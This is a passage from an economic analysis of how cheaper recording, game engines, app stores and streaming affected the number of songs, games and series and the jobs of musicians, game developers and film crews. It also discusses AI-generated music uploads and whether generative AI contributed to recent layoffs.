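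Next they simulated the American market of 2011 without about 90,000 of that year's new songs, the two-thirds that had looked least promising. Listeners lost $10.1 million in benefit, measured as the value they place on music beyond what they pay for it. When the simulation instead removed the two-thirds that actually sold worst, listeners lost only $0.5 million. Cheap entry was therefore worth almost 20 times as much to listeners as it would have been if labels could foresee every hit.

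That ratio depends heavily on how well labels can forecast. It falls from almost 20 to 7.6 if forecasts explain 43% of the variation instead of 32%, and a good talent scout may know things the data don't include. The dollar gains are small in both cases because listeners still had over two million other songs to choose from. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that all the songs made possible by cheaper production since 2000 brought a benefit of about $43 million in 2011, in a market with $7 billion of sales.

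Listeners can benefit without musicians gaining jobs. If someone spends a dollar on a song they love instead of one they merely like, they are better off, but musicians as a group earn the same amount. The study also doesn't show whether cheaper music makes people spend more, because Aguiar and Waldfogel had no song-by-song prices and assumed a price elasticity of 1, the value at which a small price cut leaves total spending unchanged.

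Their cost estimates reveal more about work. They assume that labels and musicians keep releasing songs until the least promising one is expected only to break even. On that basis, the cost of releasing such a song fell from about $1,800 to $19, roughly a hundredfold, while the number of releases only tripled. At the federal minimum wage, $19 pays for less than three hours of work. If paid labour on each of these songs fell in proportion to cost, the growth in releases was far too small to offset it. The $19 estimate counts only a song's first year of American sales and leaves out concerts, and successful acts still spend far more on recording.

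### Where jobs disappeared and where they grew

US sound-recording employment fell from 31,923 in 2002 to 24,369 in 2017, according to a Census Bureau survey of firms reported by Waldfogel. Figures for each part of the industry give a clearer idea of the cause.

| Type of firm | Staff, 2002 | Staff, 2017 | Revenue, 2002 | Revenue, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record companies and others | 19,830 | 12,751 | $15.4 billion | $7.9 billion |
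| Music publishers | 5,943 | 6,197 | $4.6 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Recording studios | 6,150 | 5,421 | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |

Recording studios were the most exposed to competition from home recording, yet they lost only 12% of their staff. Record companies lost more than a third of theirs as their revenue, measured in 2017 dollars, halved. This suggests that falling sales eliminated more of these jobs than recording software did, although digital delivery also left companies with fewer discs to make and ship. Studios may also have cut staff before 2002. A second Census series, however, shows almost no change in the industry's payroll employment between 1999 and 2016.

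By contrast, household surveys, which include the self-employed, show that the number of Americans working mainly as musicians and singers rose from about 200,000 in 2000 to almost 280,000 in 2016. Their total earnings also rose, but average earnings fell. Waldfogel found that pay in the middle and at the top of the range held steady while pay at the bottom dropped substantially. Most likely, many people joined the occupation but earned little from it, perhaps working part-time. Growth in full-time equivalents was therefore probably well below the roughly 40% rise in headcount.

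It is also hard to attribute the increase in musicians to cheaper recording, because the survey includes people who play at weddings, in orchestras and on tour, and American concerts took in $4.35 billion in 2011. Tax records, which are a closer measure of recording work, show that the number of self-employed people and other businesses without employees in sound recording rose from about 11,000 in 1999 to about 25,000 in 2016. Those figures include anyone with receipts of $1,000 or more, and average receipts fell as the number grew.

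### Making a living from streams

Musicians often complain that streaming pays too little to live on. Waldfogel quotes the musician David Lowery, who earned $16.89 when the internet radio service Pandora played one of his songs a million times. That was only Lowery's share of the songwriting royalty, so it understates what the song earned.

Music streaming in the United States brought in $4.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the record companies' trade body (RIAA, *2026 Mid-Year Music Industry Revenue Report*, 2026). Americans played 732.7 billion songs on demand over the same months (Sherman, *Latin and country surge in the US*, 2026). That comes to about two-thirds of a cent per play, or slightly less, since the revenue includes some video and internet radio. A solo artist who kept all of it would need about 4.5 million plays a year to earn $30,000. One whose label passed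 on a fifth would need more than 22 million, and a four-piece band on the same terms would need four times that for each member to earn $30,000.

Few songs are likely to reach such numbers. In Aguiar and Waldfogel's data for 2011, the 100,000 best-selling tracks accounted for more than 95% of American sales, and over two million others shared the rest. If CDs sold in the same pattern, those other tracks earned an average of less than $170 each that year, before shops and labels took their cut. The data cover downloads, and streaming may have spread the money more widely since. But the average would have to rise enormously before a typical release could pay anyone a wage. For most musicians, a recording is more useful for attracting concert bookings, teaching or commissions.

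### The studio assistant

For decades, many recording engineers learned their trade in commercial studios. Beginners often started as runners, who made tea and fetched cables, and later became assistants. An assistant set up microphones, operated the tape machine and wrote down the position of every control on the mixing desk so that the engineer could restore the settings the next day. Assistants watched experienced engineers for a long time before running sessions themselves. Geoff Emerick joined EMI's London studios as a 15-year-old assistant in 1962, and by 1966 he was the Beatles' engineer.

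Software eliminated some of these tasks even in studios that stayed busy. A computer saves the settings with the song and can jump to any point in a recording, so nobody has to write them down or wind tape. A musician working alone at home doesn't need an assistant.

According to Census figures, American recording studios had 6,566 employees at the 2007 peak, including managers and receptionists, so they cannot have had many assistants. Total staff fell by about 1,100 over the next ten years. The figures do not separate assistants from senior engineers, so it is unclear how many assistant jobs were lost. If studios kept their senior people, assistant jobs could have fallen by a larger percentage than total staff.

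Many beginners now learn from college courses, online tutorials and their own recordings, then look for their first paid work mixing or producing songs for other independent musicians. This is easier to start than a studio career, which often meant moving to a city such as London, Nashville or Los Angeles and persuading a manager to hire them. But studio assistants earned a wage, however low, while they learned from an engineer who corrected their mistakes, whereas home producers earn nothing until they find customers. As in animation, much of the cost of training has moved from employers to beginners.

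### Songs made by AI

Anyone can now type a description into a music generator and get back a finished song, vocals included. Deezer, based in Paris, has used software since early 2025 to detect such songs among its uploads. It received 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* reported 60,000 a day by January 2026, or 39% of all new tracks, and 75,000 by April, or 44%. In July the number was 90,000, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026), and the share was at least half, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*.

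These percentages imply that other uploads stayed at about 95,000 a day between January and April. So far AI songs seem to have added to other releases rather than replacing them, though some of those will be partly AI-made. The number of titles has roughly doubled with very little extra paid work.

People rarely listen to most of these songs. In April, AI tracks made up between 1% and 3% of plays on Deezer. The company judged about 85% of those plays fraudulent, typically generated by bots to collect royalties, and it does not pay for fraudulent plays. Genuine plays of AI tracks were therefore less than half a percent of all plays. That may understate demand, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. By October it had excluded more than 42 million of them, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

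AI songs may have reached more people on other services. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from rival services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In an eight-country survey published with that figure, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track may amount to very little listening, but these figures suggest that many people will save an AI song without noticing what it is. If such songs get a larger share of genuine plays, they will take royalties from musicians even if total streaming revenue keeps growing.

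## Mobile games and the opening of digital game stores

Cheaper recording multiplied the number of songs without clearly creating more work for musicians. Video games look more encouraging, because the number of games and the number of people paid to make them both grew for more than a decade after Apple and Google opened their app stores in 2008. People who expect AI to expand film-making often cite this period. But lower costs were only part of the reason for the growth, since smartphones also gave a huge number of people a new device to play games on.

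### What became cheaper

Before the app stores, a studio selling a console game usually needed a publisher to fund it, win the console maker's approval, press the discs and ship them to shops. On Apple's App Store, a developer could pay $99 a year, upload a game and keep 70% of its sales revenue. The PC market opened more slowly. Valve's download store, Steam, had sold other companies' games since 2005, but Valve's staff chose which ones to accept. In 2012 Valve began letting users vote on new games, and since 2017 it has accepted almost any game for a $100 fee.

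Development also got cheaper, mainly because of ready-made game engines, the software that draws a game's graphics, detects collisions, plays sounds and reads the controls. Studios used to write their own engine or license one, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Unity released a free version of its engine in 2009, and Epic Games let anyone start using its Unreal Engine for free in 2015. These two engines now dominate; in a survey by the organisers of the Game Developers Conference, 42% of developers mainly used Unreal and 30% used Unity. An engine saves a studio a lot of specialist programming, but people still have to design the levels and draw and animate the characters.

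Phone games were also much smaller than console games. The Finnish studio Rovio made *Angry Birds* (2009) for a reported €100,000, when a big console game cost tens of millions. *Angry Birds* was a simpler product that would have been fairly cheap to make in any year, so most of that gap did not come from better tools.

### New players as well as cheaper games

By 2012 about a billion people had a smartphone. Many of them had never owned a console, and they could now play on a bus or in a queue. Companies would have wanted to sell games to these people even if production costs had not fallen. Economists would call this a shift in demand, which Bessen's elasticity condition does not cover.

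No one can separate the effects of smartphones and lower costs exactly, but PC games offer a partial comparison. PC developers got the same engines and could also sell downloads, but they didn't gain a billion customers from a new device. The number of games released on Steam still rose sharply, which suggests that low costs and open access were enough to greatly increase the number of titles. However, most of the growth in the industry's revenue came from phones.

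Prices fell for a separate reason. Most successful phone games cost nothing to download and make money from advertising or from players who buy extra lives, costumes or faster progress. A free game reaches far more people than one that costs $5, and its keenest players can spend hundreds of dollars. Studios could have adopted this model even if their production costs had stayed the same.

### Did jobs keep up with titles?

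Steam has the clearest yearly record of new games. Comparable figures for the phone stores are hard to find, because neither Apple nor Google publishes long-run counts of new games and both remove old ones in bulk. LevelUp's *More Than 700 New Games Debuted on Steam Last Week* (2026) gives 436 releases on Steam for 2013. Notebookcheck's *Steam averages almost 70 new games a day in 2026* (2026) reports later counts from the tracking site SteamDB.

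Sweden and Finland have large game industries, and their trade bodies regularly count employees. The Swedish figures come from the *Games Developer Index* (2018) and a later edition by the trade body Dataspelsbranschen (2026). In Finland, the trade body Neogames (2019) reported about 3,200 employees, up 16% in two years, which implies roughly 2,750 in 2016. Neogames' figure for the end of 2024 comes from the newsletter gamedevreports.

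| Year | New games on Steam | Game jobs in Sweden | Game revenue in Sweden | Game jobs in Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 436 | 2,534 | €757 million | |
| 2016 | 4,648 | 4,291 | €1.3 billion | about 2,750 |
| 2024 | 18,478 | 9,130 | about €3.2 billion | 3,800 |
| 2025 | 21,344 | | | |

From 2016 to 2024, yearly releases on Steam roughly quadrupled (19% a year), while game industry employment rose by 113% in Sweden (10% a year) and about 38% in Finland (4% a year). Employment per new Steam game therefore fell by 46% in Sweden and 65% in Finland. The gap is far wider if measured from 2013, with releases up 42-fold and Swedish jobs up 3.6-fold, but much of the early surge in releases came from Valve relaxing its rules.

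This comparison measures the gap only roughly, because it sets a worldwide PC store against two national workforces that also make phone and console games. Sweden and Finland are also unusually successful, so employment elsewhere may have grown less. Still, total paid work clearly increased in both countries, which meets the accounting definition of a full offset, but the smartphone boom makes it impossible to tell whether cheaper production caused the increase.

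Employment in Finland's games industry grew because existing games needed more staff, even as studios released fewer new ones. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Finnish games industry employed over 3,000, brought in over $2b in 2018*, Finnish studios had been publishing 150 to 200 new games a year, but the number dropped to around 100 in 2018, when employment reached a record. PocketGamer.biz's *Finnish games industry's revenue and profit declines in 2024 despite Supercell boon* (2025) reports only 120 games since 2023. If those were released over two years, Finland went from roughly 16 employees per new game in 2016 to more than 60.

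### Most games earn very little

The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the top 1% of publishers took 93% of app-store revenue in the third quarter of 2019. The estimate covers all apps, but games bring in most of the revenue.

User reviews give a rough idea of a game's sales on Steam. Near the end of 2025, Tech4Gamers' *Steam Sees Over 19K Game Releases This Year, Sets A New Record* (2025) counted 7,098 of that year's releases with fewer than ten reviews, or about 37%. About 2,200 of these had none. Analysts usually assume a few dozen sales per review, so a $10 game in this group has probably earned less than $5,000 before Valve's commission and any costs. Some of these games are student or hobby projects whose makers never expected an income. The marketing blog How To Market A Game disputes the common conclusion that Steam has too many games.

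The number of modest successes is growing. Valve told developers that a record 5,863 games earned over $100,000 in 2025 (gamedevreports, 2026, *Valve*). But that figure includes games of any age. Steam added almost 40,000 games in 2024 and 2025 alone, so at most 15% of its catalogue can have earned that much, and the true share must be considerably lower. A game that earns $100,000 leaves its developer about $70,000 after commission, enough for one person's salary and little else.

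Jobs are similarly concentrated. Sweden has more than 1,100 game companies, but only 202 have five or more staff and 19 have over 100, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Sweden's games industry in numbers* (2026). Roughly 900 companies, or four in five, employ zero to four people. Counting them as new businesses overstates how much the opening of the stores helped employment.

### The cost of finding players

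When a store adds 50 games a day, a new game needs some way to reach players. Mobile studios mostly buy advertisements and pay for each download. Suppose a small team spends $200,000 making a puzzle game, and each new player brings in $3 on average. At $1 per download, the team can spend $300,000 to gain 300,000 players, who bring in $900,000. That leaves a good profit even after the store's commission. But rival studios see the same opportunity and bid up the price of advertising. Once it reaches $2 per download, the commission and advertising take almost all the revenue, and the team cannot recover its development costs.

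Cheaper development can make this worse, because it lets more studios bid for advertising. The money saved on programmers and artists then goes to the companies that sell the ads, and neither players nor game workers benefit. Apple's 2021 privacy rules also made it harder for studios to target ads at likely spenders. PocketGamer.biz describes the mobile game market as increasingly competitive and expensive, and GDC (2026) reported that makers of casual phone games were focusing on keeping existing players because new ones were so hard to win.

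### Games that stay in production

Studios used to release a game and start another. Now many games run as continuing services, with new levels, characters and events every few weeks for as long as enough people play. The work includes designing this material, fixing bugs, running servers, catching cheats and studying what players do. For example, if 20 people spend two years making a game, they do 40 person-years of work. If the game succeeds and 30 people then run it for ten years, they do another 300 person-years, seven and a half times as much as it took to make.

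Neogames suspects that this explains why Finland released fewer games while employing more people. The work also tends to be steadier than film work because the studio earns money every month and does not have to let its crew go between productions.

But successful services also take players from new games. Players spent $1.16 billion on Epic Games' PC store in 2025, but only $400 million of it on other companies' games. Most of the rest presumably went on *Fortnite*, which Epic released in 2017. These jobs are not secure either. Suvi K recounts in *IGDA Helsinki Meetup and the State of Gaming Industry in Finland* that Rovio announced layoffs in October 2025 because its puzzle game *Angry Birds Dream Blast* had missed its targets.

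A popular film can earn a studio money for decades, but the studio doesn't employ a crew to keep working on it, as it might for a game that is regularly updated. Sequels provide more work, though usually years later and often for different people. Television is closer to the games model. Soap operas keep writers, actors and crews busy for most of the year, and *The Simpsons* has employed animators since 1989. An AI-assisted series that released weekly episodes and responded to its audience could work in a similar way, but it would create lasting jobs only if people still made most of each episode and viewers kept paying, as game players do.

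### The contraction since 2022

Game companies hired heavily early in the pandemic, when people stuck at home played more, but began cutting back in 2022. The ASGC tracker counted more than 15,000 layoffs in 2024, 9,197 in 2025 and 10,977 in 2026 up to early November, according to 3DM's *2026年全球游戏行业裁员岗位达10977个 已超过2025年全年* (2026). Its full-year projection is about 13,000. Counting methods vary widely, and IANS's *Gaming industry layoffs top 3,700 globally in 2026 so far* (2026) reported only about 3,700 verified cuts by mid-June. Epic accounted for around 1,000 of them, Ubisoft for 680 and Bungie for 400.

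These trackers do not subtract people whom other companies hired. Swedish game employment rose from 8,445 in 2022 to 9,089 in 2023, according to the *Game Developer Index 2024* (2024), and then barely changed in 2024. Finnish companies, including their foreign branches, added about 200 people between 2022 and 2024, according to Neogames' *The Finnish Game Industry Report 2024*. By the end of 2024, employment in the two countries had nearly stopped growing but had not fallen.

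Three GDC surveys of game workers, published in January 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, cover more recent cuts.

| Share of respondents | 2025 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job to layoffs in the past year | 11% | 17% | about 23% |
| Lost a job to layoffs in the past two years | | 28% | 34% |
| Of those, still without a new job | | 48% | 54% |
| Use generative AI at work | | 36% | 40% |
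| Think generative AI is bad for the industry | 30% | 52% | over half |

The November figures are from GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years*, except those on AI, which are from Lane (2026), *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*. GamesRadar+ reports that 68% of the people laid off had lost their jobs in the past year, and the 23% in the table is 68% of the 34%.

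Americans, who are more likely to have lost a job, made up 63% of the November sample, compared with 54% in January. This explains little of the increase. If their share had stayed at 54%, the two-year figure would have been about 33%, still well above January's 28%. A larger problem is that people choose whether to answer, and those who have just lost a job may be more willing to take part. The survey is therefore better evidence that job losses rose than of how many people lost their jobs.

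Unemployment among respondents also rose from 13% to 21% (林, 2026, *遊戲開發者大會報告：三分之一從業人員遭裁 AI 應用衝擊勞動市場*). More than a quarter of those still looking for work after a layoff had sent at least 100 applications.

The downturn has hit some countries harder than others. A rebate scheme in New Zealand paid game studios NZ$21.9 million in its third year. NZ On Air's *Game Development Sector Rebate* (2026) reports that studios returning to the scheme had grown their staff by 14% on average. These studios employ 1,124 full-time-equivalent workers, so the subsidy comes to about NZ$19,500 per worker. The 14% average leaves out studios that closed or failed to qualify again.

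### AI, interest rates and over-hiring

The cuts began before generative AI could do much of the work in a game. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to over 5% in 2023. Higher rates greatly affect companies that spend money for years before selling anything. If investors want a 1% annual return, a dollar of sales four years from now is worth 96 cents today. At 6% it is worth 79 cents, so a project that would just break even at 1% loses money. Publishers and investors now often want a working prototype before they commit any money, according to GDC.

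Cheap money had also encouraged companies to grow too fast. The number of people Swedish game companies employed abroad rose from 3,253 in 2019 to 16,494 in 2022, largely because groups such as Embracer were buying foreign studios. Embracer began closing and selling studios after a $2 billion deal fell through in 2023, and Swedish companies' foreign workforce has since dropped to about 11,000. Some of the roughly 5,500 people no longer counted still work at the same studios under new owners.

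Game companies rarely cite AI as a reason for layoffs. In GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), respondents affected by layoffs could name up to three reasons their company had given. Restructuring was the most common at 43%, followed by budget cuts and market conditions at 38% each. Only 6% named AI or automation. Companies may have avoided mentioning AI because many players dislike it, but how respondents used it in January 2026 also suggests that it played a small role. Of the 36% who used generative AI at work, 81% used it for research or brainstorming and only 19% used it to make images or other game assets. Those making assets were about 7% of all respondents, too few to explain why more than a quarter had lost jobs.

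PlayGround.ru's *За последние 4 года в игровой индустрии сократили более 57 тысяч сотрудников* reports over 57,000 layoffs worldwide in four years but hardly any at Japanese studios, which have access to the same AI tools. But Japanese law makes it hard to dismiss permanent staff, so AI could be reducing hiring there without causing layoffs.

On this evidence, higher interest rates, over-hiring and the end of the pandemic boom explain most of the cuts up to 2025. AI's share may be growing. By November 2026, 70% of respondents at studios that make only phone games were using it, according to 林. Other causes of the 2026 cuts, according to 3DM's *2026游戏业裁员超万人 29家工作室关门 日均44人失业* (2026), include a memory shortage that made consoles and PCs more expensive, and publishers' fear of releasing games near the launch of *Grand Theft Auto VI*. AI may also reduce employment without automating any work,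 by attracting money that would otherwise have paid for games. One programmer in India complained to GDC that investors wanted their money back to put it into "the current fad (genAI)".

### Junior hiring

Layoff counts miss people who never got a first job, and GDC's main survey reaches few beginners. Only 12% of the January respondents had worked in the industry for two years or less, so GDC also questioned 50 students and about 100 teachers. Of the students, 74% worried about their job prospects, and some complained that there were no entry-level jobs and that laid-off workers with more experience were competing for the remaining jobs. One had applied for internships for three years without success. Of the teachers, 87% had seen the downturn affect their students' chances of finding work in games or expected it to.

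These samples are tiny, but other evidence from Finland is consistent with them. Neogames reported that studios needed 450 to 1,000 new employees over the next couple of years. They recruited abroad almost exclusively for specialists, and the share of foreign staff rose from 30% to about 35%. Suvi K, who studies games at a Finnish university, called looking for work in Finland "miserable". An industry can have too few experienced people and too many beginners at the same time, and AI need not be the cause of either.

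AI could still make things harder for beginners who do get hired. Respondents to the November survey worried that junior developers who relied too much on AI would not learn essential skills, though the survey did not test anyone's skills.

### How well the comparison fits AI film

The history of app stores supports part of the optimistic case for AI film. When development became cheap and anyone could publish, small teams made successful games that large publishers would probably have turned down. *Minecraft* began in 2009 as one Swedish programmer's project, and the company he founded, Mojang, is now among Sweden's largest game businesses, according to Outlook Respawn. We can't rule out a similar success by someone making films alone at home.

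But AI video has not come with a new device. Its potential viewers already have phones, televisions and more video than they could ever watch. Micro-dramas did add new viewing time on phones, but the market for AI versions quickly became crowded too. Filmmakers also have fewer ways to earn more from a keen fan than game studios, which can sell the same player new items every month.

Game engines and generative AI also save different kinds of work. A free engine spared small studios from writing graphics software, which they could not have afforded to do anyway, but people still did the drawing and animation. Generative AI can make the images, so the extra AI-assisted titles would bring artists less work than the extra games did.

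Games offer early evidence of what happens when AI makes production cheaper. The makers of about a fifth of the games released on Steam in 2025 disclosed using generative AI, and all games with such a disclosure had earned an estimated $660 million, according to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026). Steam releases rose by 16% in 2025 and by another 19% in the first half of 2026, when they reached about 12,000, according to Inven Global's *New Steam Releases Hit Record High of 720 in One Week*. Over the same period, a growing share of game workers lost their jobs. AI probably did not cause most of those losses, but the thousands of extra games did not create enough work to offset them.

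## Streaming television: the boom to 2022 and the contraction since

Cheaper tools let far more people release songs and games. Television boomed over much the same years, although series were not getting cheaper to film. Streaming companies ordered more series and often spent more per episode than broadcasters had. This spending raised demand for new titles directly, so it is a good test of how many jobs such demand creates and how long they last.

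### What streaming changed

A broadcast network fills about three hours of prime time a night, so it cannot add a drama without dropping something else. Cable channels had the same limit and also had to persuade cable companies to carry them. A streaming service can offer any number of series at once over internet connections that viewers already pay for. Distribution became cheap, but production costs rose. Netflix reportedly spent about $30 million on each episode of the fourth season of *Stranger Things* (2022), as much as many feature films cost.

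Seasons also got shorter. Networks sold advertising around every episode, so they wanted a hit to run for 22 or more episodes a year. Streaming services needed to attract subscribers, and a new series did that better than the fifteenth episode of an old one, so seasons of eight or ten episodes became normal. Two short series may therefore involve less filming than one long network season.

### Series and jobs

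The best-known count of American series comes from the cable network FX, whose researchers tally English-language scripted series on all channels and services. BusinessWorld's *‘Peaked TV’* credits FX's chairman, John Landgraf, with coining the term "peak TV" for the boom. FX's count nearly tripled from 210 in 2009 to a record 600 in 2022, then fell to 516 in 2023. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) describes a Los Angeles County study with a more recent count, which covers only streaming series.

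The table shows both counts alongside average employment for each year. The national job figures are averages of the monthly data in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). The Los Angeles figures come from *All Employees* in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database.

| Year | Scripted series (FX) | Streaming series (county study) | US film and video production jobs | Los Angeles film and sound jobs |
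|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 455 | | 243,000 | |
| 2019 | 532 | 260 | 244,000 | |
| 2020 | 493 | | 192,000 | |
| 2021 | 560 | | 258,000 | 126,800 |
| 2022 | 600 | 539 | 280,000 | 149,900 |
| 2023 | 516 | | 228,000 | 109,800 |
| 2024 | | | 217,000 | 109,600 |
| 2025 | | 414 | 193,000 | 101,100 |

The two counts of series measure different things, presumably because the county's figure includes reality shows and documentaries. If both counted only scripted series, streaming would have accounted for all but about 60 of them in 2022, which is far too many.

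From 2016 to 2022, the number of scripted series rose 32%, while production employment rose 15%. Between 2016 and 2019, FX's count of series rose 17% and production jobs hardly changed. Jobs increased in 2021 and 2022, but by then studios were also catching up on work the pandemic had delayed. Shorter seasons probably explain part of the gap between series and job growth, as does filming abroad, which adds to the count of series but not to American employment.

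After the boom ended, the number of streaming series fell 23% between 2022 and 2025, but production employment fell 31%. There were still 59% more streaming series in 2025 than in 2019, but that growth did not keep total industry employment from falling 21% over the same period. That total also includes people who make cinema films, commercials and series for ordinary television, and some of the new streaming series replaced cable series.

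Counts of series also don't reflect budgets. AllYourScreens, a television news site, objected that FX's tally counts an expensive series such as *Andor* the same as a cheap original for the small service BET+. Hours worked are a better measure, and they fell about as much as jobs did. Behind-the-camera workers logged 36% fewer hours than in 2022, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Washington Times (2026).

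### Reconciling the job figures

News reports give several figures for the fall in employment since 2022. Most are compatible, because they cover different places, periods and kinds of job.

| Fall | Place | Period | Jobs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (89,000 jobs) | United States | October 2022 to January 2026 | Film and video production |
| 36% (104,000) | United States | October 2022 to February 2026 | Film and video production |
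| About 30% (41,000) | Los Angeles County | 2022 to late 2024 | Film and sound recording, including cinemas |
| 33% (49,000) | Los Angeles County | 2022 average to 2025 average | Film and sound recording, including cinemas |
| 36% (53,000) | Los Angeles County | 2022 peak to 2025 average | Film and television, private employers only |

The first two rows differ by only one month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 200,200 production jobs in January 2026 and a preliminary 185,200 in February. Monthly figures often jump around as big productions start and finish, so saying that the country has lost about a third of these jobs is safer than quoting either percentage. The fall of more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026 that is sometimes reported for Los Angeles matches the national figures in both dates and size.

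The Washington Times wrote that 41,000 workers "left the industry", but payroll figures count jobs, not people. If an editor worked for two companies in one month of 2022 and works for one today, the figures show one lost job.

Revisions to employment data can also make it look as if jobs were lost when they weren't. In December 2025, FRED's *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* put national employment in November at 392,000. By February 2026, another FRED page gave 349,500 for the same month. The second figure is not seasonally adjusted, but that could hardly explain a gap of 42,500, and the Bureau revises its payroll estimates early each year. Subtracting a figure published in 2026 from one published in 2025 will therefore overstate the decline.

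The contraction has slowed since 2023 but has not ended. Film and sound recording companies, including cinemas, employed 328,400 people in October 2026, the latest month with a national figure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*. They employed 337,400 in March 2026 and 350,700 in March 2025, according to TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March*. In Los Angeles County, the same industries lost 6,700 jobs in the year to May 2026, according to People Matters. Unemployment among people who last worked in these industries rose from 7.9% in July to 19.3% in October, but the household survey behind that rate reaches few film workers and its monthly results are erratic.

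### Spending to win subscribers

Subscription revenue did not cover the cost of the boom. Media companies had begun trying to compete with Netflix in 2013, and around 2020 several launched their own services, including Disney+, HBO Max and Peacock. Investors judged these services mainly by how fast they gained subscribers and accepted losses, hoping that the survivors would eventually make large profits. Disney's streaming business lost about $1.5 billion in a single quarter of 2022.

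A hypothetical example shows how easily such spending can fall. A service with 50 million subscribers paying $10 a month earns $6 billion a year. It spends $8 billion on programmes, so it loses $2 billion before other costs. Investors then ask for a profit of $1 billion. If the service raises its price by 15% and nobody cancels, revenue reaches $6.9 billion. That leaves $5.9 billion for programmes, 26% less than before, even though viewers are paying more and watching just as much.

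Investors began pressing streaming companies for profits in 2022. That April, Netflix announced its first loss of subscribers in more than a decade, and its share price fell by over a third in a day. Rising interest rates also made distant profits less attractive, as they did for games companies. Axios' *"Peak TV" reaches its end as scripted shows fall* (2024) attributes the drop in scripted series to pressure for profits after years of over-investment. BusinessWorld adds that Disney, Netflix and others cancelled shows and cut budgets for the same reason.

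Otis College (2026), a Los Angeles art school that reports annually on California's creative industries, also blames a boom and bust in production budgets. Budget cuts hurt Los Angeles County more, according to Otis, because the average production there employs more people than productions elsewhere. The county's film, television and sound companies lost 10% of their jobs in the year to autumn 2025.

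Employment followed these budgets. Film crews used much the same cameras, lights and editing software in 2024 as in 2022, yet the country had 63,000 fewer production jobs. Distribution did not become more expensive either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that labour productivity in film and sound recording rose 21% in 2023, mainly because months of strikes by writers and actors cut hours by 14.8%, not because of new technology. Output rose by only 3.7%, as cinemas and streaming services went on selling films and series that crews had finished earlier.

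### Strikes

Writers were on strike from May to September 2023, and actors from July to November. Splitting the national job losses by date shows how much of the decline happened outside those months.

| Period | Change in US production jobs |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to April 2023, before the strikes | −37,300 |
| April to October 2023, during the strikes | −47,700 |
| October 2023 to February 2024, as people returned to work | +28,700 |
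| February 2024 to February 2026 | −47,600 |

The strikes and the rebound together removed a net 19,000 jobs, less than a fifth of the total loss. This figure may understate the strikes' effect, since a long stoppage gave studios time to abandon projects they would otherwise have made. Almost all of the loss before the strikes came in January 2023, and a drop that sudden may be partly an artifact of the data.

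Other evidence suggests that the decline started before the 2023 strikes. TBI Vision's *FX’s Landgraf predicts end of ‘peak TV’, unveils 2022 scripted numbers* reported that the number of brand-new series slipped from 252 in 2021 to 248 in 2022. Landgraf later said the strikes contributed to the fall in 2023 but that he thought it had begun before them. A writers' strike does not explain the losses of 2026 either. The Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) announced that the union's members had approved a new contract that April, before it was due to take effect.

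### Production moving elsewhere

Runaway production, the local name for filming that leaves Los Angeles or the United States, is a bigger factor. The FRED Blog reports that California's share of national film and sound jobs has fallen from about 45% in the 1990s to below 30%, and that states such as Georgia invested heavily in attracting productions. Los Angeles County's share of American streaming series fell from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025. That is about 90 series in 2019 and 98 in 2025, so the county gained only about eight of the 154 series added nationally.

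Television filming on location in Los Angeles fell from 18,560 days in 2021 to 6,582 in 2025, according to KFGO. Each production's shooting day counts once, regardless of crew size, so this 65% drop does not mean that 65% of jobs disappeared. The number of scripted films and series shot in the county fell less, from 228 in 2022 to 157 in 2024, according to TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*.

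Most of the film and television jobs Los Angeles has lost since 2022 were clearly part of a national contraction, which moves to other American states cannot explain. Between 2022 and 2025, the city lost 36% of its film and television jobs while the country lost 31% of its production jobs, though the two percentages use slightly different definitions. If Los Angeles had matched the national rate, it would have kept about 8,000 of the 53,000 jobs it lost.

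Some of that national contraction reflects work going abroad. The share of major studios' television episodes filmed at least partly in the United States has dropped from 96% to 70%, according to a union-commissioned study described in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*. The share of their television cast and crew working on such productions fell from 86% to 58%. If total work had stayed the same, that shift would have cut American employment on these shows by about a third. The unions want government support for domestic production, which gives them a reason to stress foreign competition. Foreign production is no longer making up for American cuts. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, reports that production spending has fallen internationally and that California's larger tax incentive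 has only softened the local decline.

### Mergers and AI

Mergers eliminate duplicate departments and leave producers with fewer companies to sell a series to. Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery closed only in the autumn of 2026, according to a Deadline headline carried by NewsNow's *Writers Guild of America News*, so most of its effect is still to come. *Over 4K LA Film, TV Jobs at Risk in Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* (2026) reported Los Angeles County's August estimate that the deal put about 4,500 local film and television jobs at risk over three years. Hall gives a figure of about 2,500 for Greater Los Angeles. Even the higher estimate is less than a tenth of the number of jobs the county had already lost.

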